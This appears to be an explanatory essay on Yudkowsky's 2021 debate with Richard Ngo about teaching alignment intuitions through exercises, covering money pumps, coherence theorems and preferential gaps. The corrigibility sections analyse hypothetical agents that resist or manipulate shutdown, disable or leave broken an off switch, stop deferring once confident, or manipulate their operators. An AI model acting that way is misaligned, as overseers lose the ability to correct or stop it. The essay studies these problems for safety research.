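# Yudkowsky's claim that alignment intuitions come from working problems oneself

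## What Yudkowsky said about where his intuitions come from

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. He expects people to build AI systems far more capable than themselves, and he thinks human extinction will probably follow because it is so hard to align such systems, meaning to get them to pursue what their makers intend. In September 2021 he debated this with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher. They typed in a chatroom for several hours at a time, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. MIRI published the logs late that year, nearly unedited, along with Yudkowsky's exchanges with other researchers. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an index to the logs, lists Ngo as "now at OpenAI".

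Ngo kept asking Yudkowsky for the reasoning behind his confidence. Yudkowsky kept answering that some of it rested on a way of seeing that he had acquired by working through problems and could not teach by describing it. He was responding to the points on which Ngo, a sceptic, disagreed. In a note added in November, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything he said in the discussion as his main argument. He also told Ngo that he had hardly talked about consequentialism until people began to dispute it.

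### Consequentialism, coherence and expected utility

Yudkowsky calls a plan or system consequentialist if it reliably steers events to a particular outcome by selecting actions for their results. This is distinct from the ethical theory of consequentialism. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that hosts much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment, gives the example of going to the airport because you want to be in Oxford later. The entry also covers processes that don't forecast, such as natural selection. It is still fair to say that spiders spin webs because webs catch prey.

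Choices are coherent when they do not work against each other, so that no series of trades leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. Yudkowsky gave Ngo the example of someone who trades five apples for an item on Monday, trades the item for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Each trade may have looked fine at the time, but together they leave the person with one less apple and nothing in return.

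Expected utility is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent. Suppose the traveller to Oxford values catching the flight at 100 and missing it at 0. A taxi gets there in time with probability 0.99 and costs the equivalent of 20; a bus gets there in time with probability 0.7 and costs 2. The taxi's expected utility is 99 − 20 = 79 and the bus's is 70 − 2 = 68, so the taxi is the better choice. If catching the flight is worth only 50, the taxi's falls to 29.5 and the bus's to 33, so the bus is better. The traveller prefers catching the flight in both cases, but the right choice depends on how strongly. This is why Arbital notes that an agent unsure of the results of its actions needs values for outcomes as well as a ranking of them.

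Yudkowsky thinks the structure is there whenever a mind gives some possible futures more weight than others in its planning, even though hardly anyone does this calculation on the way to an airport. He found this step very hard to get across.

### The claim, from 5 to 14 September

In his first session with Ngo, on 5 September, Yudkowsky said that doing science and taking over the world draw on much the same abilities, and that anyone who does not know what the two have in common will overestimate how far an AI could get in one without the other. When Ngo suggested looking at what they have in common, Yudkowsky answered that he had not had much luck explaining that to anybody. He said there were people to whom he could barely explain quantum mechanics, and that this was harder. Two hours later Ngo proposed digging into Yudkowsky's intuitions about how cognition works. Yudkowsky held back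 because he thought that grasping how one structure turns up in many places "might take doing homework exercises". He said that flatly telling people had got him nowhere, and that he had not worked out what the exercises were.

He gave the fullest version on 8 September. He said general points are much harder to teach by talking than specific ones. If you argue someone out of a design for a perpetual motion machine, they come back with a more complicated design, whose flaw is too complicated for them to follow. He guessed that teaching people to see an underlying structure in many places takes exercises. He thought he had extra mathematical talent in this one area, much as a colleague had more talent than he did for proving theorems formally. He said people without that talent would need to do many more exercises than he had done, and he had no good sense of which ones to give them. At the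 end of the session, he said he still had not found the exercises that would let a person see coherence in a cat crossing a room without tripping over itself.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 14 September, Ngo asked what a person's utility function is defined over. Yudkowsky replied that to hold the concept of Utility as he did, Ngo would have to do "homework exercises I don't know how to prescribe". He guessed that one set might be to find ways, a few dozen times, to pump money out of agents whose choices seem to break the rules of expected utility. He complained that other people insist on learning the hard way, whereas if someone told him that an exercise would change his mind, he would change it on the spot to save himself the effort.

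The complaint fits poorly with the rest of what Yudkowsky said. Someone who skips the exercises can adopt the conclusion, but by his own account they will lack the skill to check it against a new case.

Taken together, the remarks contain four claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject others:

1. What the learner lacks is a skill, that of recognising a pattern in cases that look unfamiliar.
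2. Working through cases builds the skill, and hearing someone state the pattern does not.
3. People with less of a particular mathematical talent need more cases.
4. Yudkowsky does not know which cases to set.

Yudkowsky's other claims are hard to test because he does not know which cases to set as exercises, and without the exercises nobody can check who learns from them. His remark about talent has the least support. He compared his own progress with his impression of other people's, and he offered the remark as part of a guess.

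An exchange about honour shows what he meant by recognising the pattern. Ngo imagined an agent whose sense of honour leads it to pass up money. Yudkowsky replied that honour either helps to steer towards some destination or is something that pressure towards other outcomes would not have produced. Ngo objected that people often do not see their own concepts that way, citing the instinct against killing. Yudkowsky called this a defect in people's ability to reflect on their consequentialist structure, not a departure from the structure. He said he could stare at something for a few seconds and work out how to read it as "navigating paths through time", while others found consequentialism only where somebody was consciously thinking about consequences in words.

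Yudkowsky expected listeners to liken him to people who can trace every evil in the world to capitalism, because he thought the typical listener in Ngo's circle had never worked with a generalisation that was both deep and useful. Much of his knowledge came from using such generalisations, so trying to convey its real source felt "doomed" to him.

### Light off the water, addition and engines

Yudkowsky took one illustration of the failure from the physicist Richard Feynman. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman*, Feynman (1997) describes teaching electricity and magnetism to future teachers in Brazil, in a building that overlooked a bay. He gave the students strips of polaroid, which lets through only light that vibrates in one direction, and asked how they could find that direction from a single strip. Nobody could answer, even after he told them to look at the light reflected from the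 bay. When he asked about Brewster's angle, they recited at once that light reflected at this angle from "a medium with an index of refraction" is completely polarised. They also knew which way it was polarised and the formula for the angle, but they had never learned that water is a medium with an index. Nobody connected any of this with the bay until he told them to look at the water through the strip and turn it.

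Feynman met the same gap elsewhere. At an oral examination, a top candidate worked out how far a sheet of material shifts a ray of light passing through it, but then could not say correctly what happens to an image seen through a tilted slab of glass. In another course, only about eight of roughly eighty students handed in the first set of problems. A delegation told Feynman that they could study without doing problems, but he concluded that the students were unable to solve them.

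So people can state a rule perfectly and miss an instance of it outside the window. Feynman's evidence that exercises are the remedy is more mixed. His students saw the polarised light after a single instruction, and one physicist he had thought a product of the Brazilian system turned out to have learned everything "by reading alone" during the war. Anyone who looked at the bay and turned the strip could also see the answer. Yudkowsky had nothing like the strip to give to Ngo, but he still told him to "just look at the water" on 14 September, when they were arguing over what expected utility theory predicts. He meant such plain facts as that people want some things more than others and expect their actions to have effects.

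Yudkowsky told Ngo that being able to see consequentialism is like understanding arithmetic, where one learner might need more cases than another. Some children who are shown that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 see straight away that the order never matters, whatever the numbers. Another child needs to watch two apples and one apple go onto the table in both orders, and may then need the lesson again with banknotes because it didn't carry over from apples to money. Yudkowsky remembered being young enough to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7", starting one number too early, and to think that a clever enough person might really get 7 that way.

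The illustration suggests why he could not find the exercises. A teacher who remembers counting "5, 6, 7" knows what to correct. Yudkowsky also described people who look up a theorem that recovers a unique utility function from an infinite number of choices, notice that nobody makes an infinite number of choices, and decide the theorem is irrelevant. He could not recall ever coming close to that mistake, so he did not know how to stop others from making it.

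In the third illustration, a beginner asks why his engine should have to obey thermodynamics when he isn't building a Carnot engine. A Carnot engine is the idealised heat engine of physics textbooks, and no real engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. The beginner thinks the law applies only to the idealised example. Yudkowsky said he met this mistake whenever he tried to show people why an agent that maximises expected utility is hard to fit with a shutdown button. They replied that they would build an agent that was good at getting things done and leave out the explicit utilities.

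He answered that people have no such formal machinery either. They contain parts that together roughly imitate consequentialism, and what they do works only to the extent that the imitation holds. A human gets food even in very different environments, so something inside must in effect be searching for movements that end in food, whatever else it is doing.

The comparison describes a beginner's mistake clearly enough, but it does not make the view as certain as thermodynamics, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it was. He told Ngo on 14 September that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would say that nobody can build the machine, and the debate would be over.

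### The third case

His evidence that working through cases builds the skill came from his own life. He told Ngo on 8 September that for some time he had two strong examples of optimisation, human intelligence and biological evolution, but they were not enough for him to form the general idea. Then he wrote an unpublished story about time travel. In its universe history had to be consistent, so everything between the start and end of a time loop had to produce exactly the conditions from which the loop began. This put strong and complicated constraints on events. No mind planned it, but the loop ended up killing the people who had built the time machine, because if they had lived they would not have let the traveller go back, or would not have kept the loop open so long. After he had worked through three problems, he said, the idea of optimisation "finally" clicked.

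Yudkowsky (2008) had already told the story in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, where he explains why two cases had left him stuck. In 2002 he was writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. He writes that two points make a dichotomy and a third forces you to generalise. He came away with the notion of an optimisation process, "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", with no mention of minds or wanting. It also changed a belief he cared about, because when he looked back at the goal system he had designed for an AI in 1997, he saw that it would have wiped out humanity, which he had failed to admit to himself for six years.

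Both accounts are Yudkowsky's recollections of his own thinking, so the second can't confirm the first. In the 2008 essay, he warns that his memory of the period is poor. He was unsure of the order of events and even of the year, and people who were there had already corrected him once. It is also impossible to tell from his story how much was due to a third case and how much to several years' thought about the other two. One commenter on the essay could not see what the big deal was, and wondered whether this came from having always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms. The comment doesn't make clear whether that reader had reached the same idea another way or had missed it.

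Yudkowsky tried to convey the third case to others by asking them to picture a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is more paperclips, as a malfunctioning time machine. The machine has no mind, but its outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. He told Ngo he did not think it had worked, because his listeners had not done the same problems he had.

### What readers took from the essays

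By 2021 Yudkowsky had also tried explaining at great length. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote hundreds of blog posts on reasoning, known as the Sequences, which drew a large following. He told Ngo that much of what people took from them was not the principles he had been trying to convey. One of those principles concerned Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability based on evidence. He wanted readers to see its structure at work whenever anyone looks at something and changes their mind, and to see that it constrains minds as thermodynamics constrains engines. In his notes on the session, Soares gave an example of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. A person's mental map of a maze is accurate only to the extent that the walls they imagine depend on the actual walls, whether or not they have heard of Bayes.

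Yudkowsky thought readers of the Sequences took away "a vague spirit of how to reason and argue" because the posts had exposed them to it over and over. This explanation agrees with his account of learning. In effect, readers learned a way of arguing from hundreds of worked examples.

He offered no test of any of this, and his verdict was an impression. The people he argued with about alignment were the ones he had failed to convince, so he would have had less occasion to notice readers who did absorb the principles. Once or twice he had also tried to write a more technical page to teach why coherent decisions imply consistent utilities. He thought that this too had fallen short, because its readers had not done even as many problems as he had, and he believed they needed to do more than he had.

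## The exercises he named, worked through

Yudkowsky said he did not know which problems to set, but he described three to Ngo in enough detail for someone to try them. One is to find ways to take money from agents whose choices break the rules of expected utility. Another is to design an agent that lets people switch it off. The last is to imagine a planner that deals only with hypothetical situations, and then give it the real situation.

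### Finding the money pump

The exercise from Ngo and Yudkowsky's debate is to find a money pump, and to do this a few dozen times. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that returns it to its starting point with less than it had. Finding a case where the agent turns down money it should want also counts.

In his notes on the debate, Soares turned Yudkowsky's fruit trades into a plan to trade 5 oranges for 2 apples, then the 2 apples for 4 oranges. Each round loses one orange. An agent that starts with 20 oranges has 4 left after 16 rounds, too few to trade again. A learner who tries to write down what the fruit is worth to this agent won't find values that fit these trades. Two apples must be worth at least as much as five oranges, and four oranges at least as much as two apples, so four oranges must be worth at least as much as five.

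The same thing can happen with beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it stays dry. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever the weather.

Yudkowsky expects someone who does enough of these exercises to notice that, in every case, the agent can stop losing only by valuing outcomes consistently and weighing them by consistent probabilities. He told Ngo that only one structure of this kind is known, and that it has "a dozen mathematical spotlights pointing at it". The spotlights are coherence theorems, which are said to show that an agent can be led into a sure loss if its choices do not maximise some expected utility.

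Ngo's agent that turns down money for the sake of honour is harder to money-pump. Suppose it refuses $100 to break a promise. If it cares more about the promise than about $100, it has lost nothing by its own standards. To show a loss, the learner has to find an inconsistency, such as the agent being willing to break an equally important promise tomorrow for $50. Then it has passed up $50 for nothing. The learner can't show such a loss if the agent is consistently honourable.

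Yudkowsky's answer to Ngo was a claim about where honour comes from, and someone could find dozens of money pumps without seeing any evidence for it. Ngo also misread the answer at first. He thought Yudkowsky meant that the agent itself would see its honour as a means to an end, but Yudkowsky meant that an onlooker could see it that way. Yudkowsky said it would not have occurred to him to attribute that much self-insight to anything less than a superintelligence.

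### The egg and the wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), went through the theorems that writers on AI safety cite and argued that none of them says what those writers need. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It says that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

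- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

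The theorem doesn't involve losing money. Arguments like the one about the rain tickets do involve a sure loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Completeness therefore needs an argument, and Thornley thinks the money pumps fail to provide one. His example is an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. If it were indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make it prefer that pot. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

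The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, and has no preference between the album and either of them. It starts with the egg and the dollar. If someone offers the album in exchange, it may well accept. If they then offer the egg alone for the album, it may accept that too. It would then have the egg without the dollar, which it likes less than what it started with.

A learner might try to repair this by having the agent trade only when it strictly prefers what it is offered. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had suggested this rule, but Thornley notes a drawback in a footnote. An agent that starts with A will refuse to swap it for B, even when it knows that it could then swap B for A+, so it misses a free dollar.

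Thornley's own rule is that the agent never chooses anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A+, it refuses A and keeps the album. This doesn't go against any preference, because it had none between A and B. To make the rule work in general, Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades are coming, and that it can work out what it would do at each later step. The agent then never enters a series of trades in which every ending is worse than something it would be giving up.

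The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends the pumps most carefully, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He gives pumps for completeness and for the other three conditions, but the pumps for those three assume completeness. His stronger pump for completeness relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. Thornley's agent breaks this principle when it refuses A because it once had A+. Thornley answers that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas an argument about AI has to show what advanced systems will do. A system that can avoid losses by remembering what it turned down has good reason to do so.

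The commenter Charlie Steiner replied that from the outside such an agent will come to look as if it had complete preferences all along. When another commenter made the same point, Thornley answered that nobody can predict anything from coherence until they specify what the preferences are about. Someone who pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if they care about flavours, but may be getting what they want if they care about the sequence of swaps. Likewise, whether Ngo's honourable agent loses anything depends on whether honour is one of the things it wants.

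Katja Grace had already defended a more modest conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that there is a pressure towards pursuing goals, but allowed that an incoherent agent may never face the situations in which it would lose. Thornley's objection goes further, because his agent would not lose even in those situations. Some readers thought his title went too far. Wentworth later offered a small theorem in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), set in a world where each action has exactly one result and the agent's values concern only the final state.

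In 2019, Wentworth wrote about an agent that won't trade mushroom pizza for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom, and concluded that it wasn't necessarily exploitable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, he says Soares convinced him this was wrong. Wentworth and Soares spoke after a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky, and *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs both the debate and the conversation.

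Soares treats the agent as a committee of two members, one who cares only about eggs and one who cares only about albums, each able to veto a trade. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether someone offers them a splendid egg for a minor album or a splendid album for a minor egg. Either trade gives one member a gain of 10 and the other a loss of 1. If they wait for the toss, the member who would lose will veto the trade. Each can expect to gain 4.5 if they agree beforehand to accept either offer. But that agreement in effect sets a rate of exchange between eggs and albums, which makes the agent's preferences less incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences.

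In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen answered with theorems meant to show that such agents need not follow a strategy worse by their own standards. A critic who commented on the paper suspected that the proposal merely moves the drift towards complete preferences to the beginning.

On Thornley's assumptions, an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being open to a sure loss. People still disagree about whether a capable agent would keep the gaps when it could gain by closing them. More practice with money pumps won't settle this, because learners are told there is a pump to find. Someone who can't find one will be tempted to think they haven't looked hard enough.

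Wentworth is also an awkward case for Yudkowsky's view of learning. He had worked on the problem himself and reached what he now considers the wrong answer. Someone else's argument changed his mind, though he might not have followed it without the earlier work.

### Designing an agent that accepts a shutdown button

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to let people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the only way to show someone why it is "unnatural" might be to have them repeatedly try to invent an agent that lets people press a shutdown button but doesn't try to make them press it, and to show them how each attempt fails.

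Suppose the agent values continuing at 10 and being shut down at 4. It will give up anything less than 6 to stop people from pressing the button. If the learner raises the value of shutdown to 12, the agent gains 2 by pressing the button itself or by frightening somebody into pressing it. Setting both values at 10 removes both motives, but the agent then has no reason to keep the button working. If the wiring fails and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1, the agent will leave the button broken.

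Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues studied more elaborate versions of this in *Corrigibility* (2015). They also wanted the agent to pass its shutdown behaviour on to any new systems it built, which an agent indifferent to the button has no reason to do. They found no proposal that met all their requirements and left the problem open.

Yudkowsky hopes the learner will begin to see why the attempts fail. Soares compared a plan that reaches a distant target to a laser that has to refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. The plan must correct for whatever might throw it off. People who press a shutdown button are another such disturbance, so the designer is asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except this kind. Yudkowsky liked the analogy and thought it showed that corrigibility conflicts with what makes a plan powerful, rather than just being a separate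 property that someone has to add. He also recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days inventing increasingly complicated designs, all of which failed.

He wanted the learner to go on to a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in which the AI is uncertain about what people want and treats their attempts to switch it off as evidence. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to people and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. If it goes ahead, it can expect 6 − 8 = −2. If it lets a well-informed person stop the plan when it is bad, it can expect 6, so it has a good reason not to disable its off switch.

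Suppose the AI has learned what it can and is now 99% sure that the plan is good. Going ahead is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7. If the person always stops a bad plan but also mistakenly stops a good one 5% of the time, deferring is worth only about 9.4, so the AI now does better by ignoring the button. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the AI has nothing more to learn from people, it goes back to pursuing its best guess about what they want.

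People want a shutdown button in case the AI's guess about what they want is wrong, so it isn't enough for a defender of Russell to reply that people lose nothing when the AI acts on a correct guess. If the true answer was never among the possibilities the AI started with, more evidence can make it confident in a false one, and then it stops deferring when people need it to defer. Russell's approach could still work if the AI starts with a wide enough range of possibilities and people act before it becomes too sure. But Yudkowsky's objection shows that uncertainty doesn't make an AI permanently corrigible.

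In 2021 Yudkowsky dismissed papers presented as solutions to the problem. He said MIRI had already considered their solutions and rejected them because they would not work for powerful agents. In one kind of paper, as he described it, researchers take a system that learns only from situations it has been in, never train it on being shut down, and then report that it hasn't learned to avoid shutdown. A system that could imagine situations it had never met could learn to avoid shutdown without that training.

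If an agent's preferences are complete, the numbers above work only when continuing and shutting down are worth exactly the same, which a designer will rarely achieve. Thornley proposes training the agent to have incomplete preferences. It would have preferences between two futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between a shorter run and a longer one. Making the longer run slightly better then wouldn't make the agent prefer it, just as the extra dollar didn't settle the choice between the egg and the album. In 2025 he published a proof that, under some further conditions, such an agent chooses as if the chances of running for a longer or shorter time didn't matter, so it wouldn't give anything up to change them. The proof gives designers a target, but it doesn't show whether training will produce these preferences in a very capable system, or whether the gap in preferences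 would last, given Soares's argument about contracts.

Aran Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), keeps the utilities and ranks them. He gives the agent five separate values, with deferring to people and keeping the off-switch usable ranked so far above the task that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. He proves that this gives corrigible behaviour in a formal off-switch game, even when the agent has learned each value with a small error. Yudkowsky would probably object to the part about learned values, since he told Ngo that optimising hard for something gets you things that go along with it in training, not the thing itself.

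These proposals don't refute Yudkowsky, who never said that a corrigible agent was impossible. He asked Ngo to add "by default" to summaries that made his view sound absolute. But the proposals affect what a learner should conclude from the exercise. Ten failed designs are good evidence that a working one will be hard to find, but weaker evidence about designs that drop an assumption all ten shared.

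### The planner that considers only hypothetical situations

The last exercise came out of an objection by Ngo. He suggested a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other, even if the situation is hypothetical. He thought this system differed from an agent trying to achieve something in its actual situation. As he later put it, the planner does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

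Yudkowsky replied with a homework exercise he considered important. The exercise is to imagine the safe-seeming planner, then give it the real situation without changing anything inside it, which makes it very dangerous. The learner should think about this until they see how close the two systems were all along. Similarly, a route planner that works for any starting point works just as well from the driver's actual location.

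He wanted the learner to notice that the danger was in the planning, not in whether the system "cared" about the real world. In his notes, Soares gave the example of a start-up plan that would succeed almost every time anyone tried it, because it includes superhumanly good methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weak points. Such a plan is frightening wherever it came from. Yudkowsky had tried to make the same point with the outcome pump, an imagined mindless device that makes a chosen outcome happen, and with the time-travel story behind it.

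Soares expected some readers to object that describing a plan differs from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed that it does, but said the planner was only "one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system. He also granted that a planner that cared only about hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build one. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one, and he thought a plan that could harm its readers in a hypothetical situation might also harm them in the real one.

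Ngo accepted that there was no fundamental difference in type between the part of a plan that solves the problem and the part that manipulates the people carrying it out, and he didn't think anyone could separate them cleanly. But he thought one could be much larger than the other. A system trained to output only a short, general description of a plan has less room for manipulation. He asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating people.

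Yudkowsky said that 1% would be lethal in a system designing molecular machines, because it would be enough to finish working out how to kill the operators. He also said that keeping the output short doesn't help, because the danger depends on how hard the plan was to find. A program that prints "go save the world" is safe, but it has done no work. To find a short plan that would save the world and that people couldn't think of themselves, a system would have to understand a great deal about the world.

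The exercise shows that a harmless-looking planner can be a small change away from a dangerous one. But Ngo asked how much of the dangerous thinking a system would do at a given level of ability, and changing the planner's input can't answer that. A route planner stays harmless when it gets the driver's real location, because it has information only about roads. Ngo was talking about systems somewhat better than people at research, and Yudkowsky about systems able to do something that would keep everyone else from building a dangerous AI, so they could both be right.

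### Working inside the framework

Yudkowsky saw a problem with his own shutdown exercise. The learner has to work within the expected-utility framework, so when the designs fail, the learner can blame the framework and drop it, like a beginner who thinks thermodynamics applies only to Carnot engines.

The money pumps are meant to show that the framework applies to any capable agent, but they show this only for agents whose preferences are already complete. Yudkowsky imagined a learner who rejects the framework because they haven't understood it. It is hard to say that Thornley skipped the exercises, since he drops one named condition, shows how an agent can do without it and still avoid a sure loss, and uses the result to design a different kind of shutdown. The appendix to *There are no coherence theorems* lists places where people have made the mistake about the theorems, including both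 Yudkowsky's suggestion of doing a few dozen money pumps and his complaint about learners who reject the framework.

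## Attempts to teach the intuitions

In their second session, on 8 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky looked for a way to proceed without the missing exercises. Ngo offered to switch from "skeptical-discussion-mode" to "learning-mode". He asked Yudkowsky to trace where the belief had come from, and then to describe the closest thing to real consequentialism in humans. He also recalled a blog post, "Write a thousand roads to Rome", which advises writers to explain an idea in many ways because a reader who misses it in one explanation may get it from another. Soares suggested continuing the debate and pointing out the teaching problem whenever it came up, and both agreed.

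### Explaining it from other angles

Yudkowsky had already tried several ways to teach the intuitions. He described consequentialism without using the word, as a search that feeds possible actions into a function that gives their results, feeds the results into a function that scores them, and picks an action with a high score. He hoped the abstract wording would push people to generalise. He also argued that a system trained to drive red cars very well will be nearly able to drive blue ones, whether or not you wanted that. He thought doing science and taking over the world had about as much in common as driving red cars and driving blue ones.

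Ngo worked through the example of a cat catching a mouse, and asked whether the consequentialism happens somewhere between recognising the mouse and moving the limbs. Yudkowsky answered that it is spread over the whole cat and its past. When a cat misses a mouse, many bits of its brain change slightly, and next time the cat just looks up the changed patterns. No part of the brain has to be searching at that moment. The patterns all point towards catching the mouse because earlier hunts shaped them, so someone who inspected the neurons one at a time could miss the consequentialism.

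Later Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, just as the visual cortex can be about which objects it recognises. Yudkowsky asked him to predict the reply, which was the closest the two came to a test. Ngo predicted that Yudkowsky would say training on human feedback about plans may produce a system whose plans people rate highly, rather than one whose plans are good. Yudkowsky actually replied that Ngo was asking for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan that works is a path through time to some outcome, so anything that produces one is doing consequentialist work, even a machine without a mind.

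Ngo's prediction was a reasonable worry about alignment, but it missed the pattern Yudkowsky wanted him to see. When Ngo heard the answer, he agreed it was a good example of what Yudkowsky had been trying to explain that morning. Feynman's students had similarly missed the example at the window until someone pointed it out.

Soares tried next, in written notes on 12 September, using an image Yudkowsky had mentioned in passing, of photons in a laser. A laser's light waves are in step, so the beam stays narrow and strong, whereas a bulb's light spreads out. Soares said that a plan is powerful when its steps reinforce each other in this way. If you forced a language model like GPT-3 to write a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would contain impossible actions and steps that undo one another. A plan whose steps all reinforce each other could force history into a narrow band. Such a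 plan is worrying because the coherence theorems suggest that it must point in some direction, but not which one.

Soares wanted to check that Ngo had understood this by having him paraphrase it. He suspected that Ngo already understood the argument and perhaps accepted it, and that the disagreement was about the next step, the claim that only laser-like plans would be strong enough to save the world. If Soares was right, better teaching would not have brought Ngo and Yudkowsky much closer. Yudkowsky liked how Soares applied the image to shutdown, but added that he already knew why the point was true, so his approval is weak evidence that the analogy helps someone who doesn't.

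At the end of his third session with Yudkowsky, on 14 September, Ngo said he had "a pretty reasonable broad outline" of Yudkowsky's views. He hadn't changed his mind much, and thought this might be mostly because he hadn't taken the time to absorb them. He expected to move toward Yudkowsky's position after thinking it over, but probably not most of the way.

After MIRI published the log, Ngo wrote that he could now come up with an analogy about as good as the laser one. He still couldn't tell why Yudkowsky found the concept so much more compelling than he did. Perhaps Yudkowsky understood its details and implications better, or they had different intuitions about how to treat high-level abstractions. Nobody graded Ngo's analogies, so this is only his own estimate. But making up a good analogy takes more than reciting a definition, so if he was right, he had learned a fair amount from being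 told.

Yudkowsky had also been working with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, on a way to convey why problem-solving rests on deep patterns that generalise. They had not published it when he spoke to Ngo. He said he had learned from the work how much there was to explain, which made him reluctant to explain it again in a chatroom. Ngo asked whether a rough outline would still be useful, even if very few people would internalise it. Yudkowsky thought it plausibly would, but didn't want to attempt it that day.

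### Setting exercises

Wentworth read the third conversation and recognised the problem. He thought an unusual number of people lack a feel for the kind of theory that carries over to many new cases, and he apologised for not knowing a fast way to teach it. He advised people to take some physics and economics classes, then look for applications of the ideas that don't resemble the ones they have seen. After that, he suggested, they should try to notice what the theories that carry over have in common and compare them with more ad hoc ones.

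He had already written a series of exercises of this kind, the Framing Practicum. Each one introduces a concept, such as stable equilibrium, and the reader has to think of three examples unlike any they have seen. Someone who knows about comparative advantage from trade between countries might find it in how two flatmates divide the chores. The better cook may still do best to leave the cooking to her flatmate if her advantage at plumbing is even larger.

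Asking learners for new examples of a pattern is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted than a money pump is, because they practise finding the pattern without being told where it is. But they may start to find it everywhere. A person who blames capitalism for everything can also produce three new examples on request, so someone has to tell learners which of their examples are wrong.

By March 2022 Ngo had published a list of his own, *Alignment research exercises*, with a few dozen problems rated from one to three stars for difficulty. He introduced it by saying that it was hard to know where to start when trying to get better at thinking about alignment. He did not present it as an answer to Yudkowsky, and much of it concerns ordinary machine learning. He warned that he hadn't tried to solve all the problems himself.

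A few of the exercises do train the kind of recognition Yudkowsky had in mind. In one, experimenters keep insects in separate groups and breed from the smaller groups, and the learner has to predict whether the insects will evolve to restrain their own breeding. When the biologist Michael Wade did this with flour beetles in the 1970s, the groups did get smaller, but the beetles had evolved to eat more of each other's eggs and larvae, which someone expecting restraint would not have predicted. In another, Ngo describes how researchers tested whether a neural network was planning by giving it more time before it had to act and seeing whether it did better. The learner has to invent a different test for planning.

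A third problem is to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve alignment. This is a method from Russell's group in which an AI learns what a person wants by interacting with them. One reader followed the link to the suggested answer and couldn't see what its assumptions about agents and utility functions had to do with an AI killing him. He argued instead that people can only demonstrate or explain so much, so nobody will be able to train a superhuman system this way. Yudkowsky's objection to Russell's approach was about what the AI does once it has nothing more to learn. The reader had found a sensible reason, but a different one. An exercise doesn't lead everyone to the same insight, and a learner working alone may never find out what they missed.

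Other readers worried about what exercises teach by accident. One thought that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had introduced ways of dividing up the subject that were hard to set aside afterwards. Another said that people absorb such assumptions with so little notice that it is extremely hard to stop seeing things through them. A learner who has done fifty problems posed in terms of utility may see utility everywhere because the problems were posed that way.

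### The list nobody else wrote

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. Near the end he wrote that reading it "cannot make somebody a core alignment researcher". He said that being his peer requires the ability to write such a list from scratch, without prompting. He had worked out these reasons without anyone arguing him into them, and he didn't know how to train others to do the same.

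This goes further than what he had told Ngo in 2021, when he thought that people could learn to see consequentialism if they did enough of the right problems. By 2022 he was talking about the ability to notice a fatal difficulty before anyone mentions it, and he described no exercises for that. His test is also hard to use, because nobody could write the list unprompted once he had published it. He left another way to pass, since he was sure that some of his analysis was mistaken and said that finding and fixing the mistakes would take the same ability.

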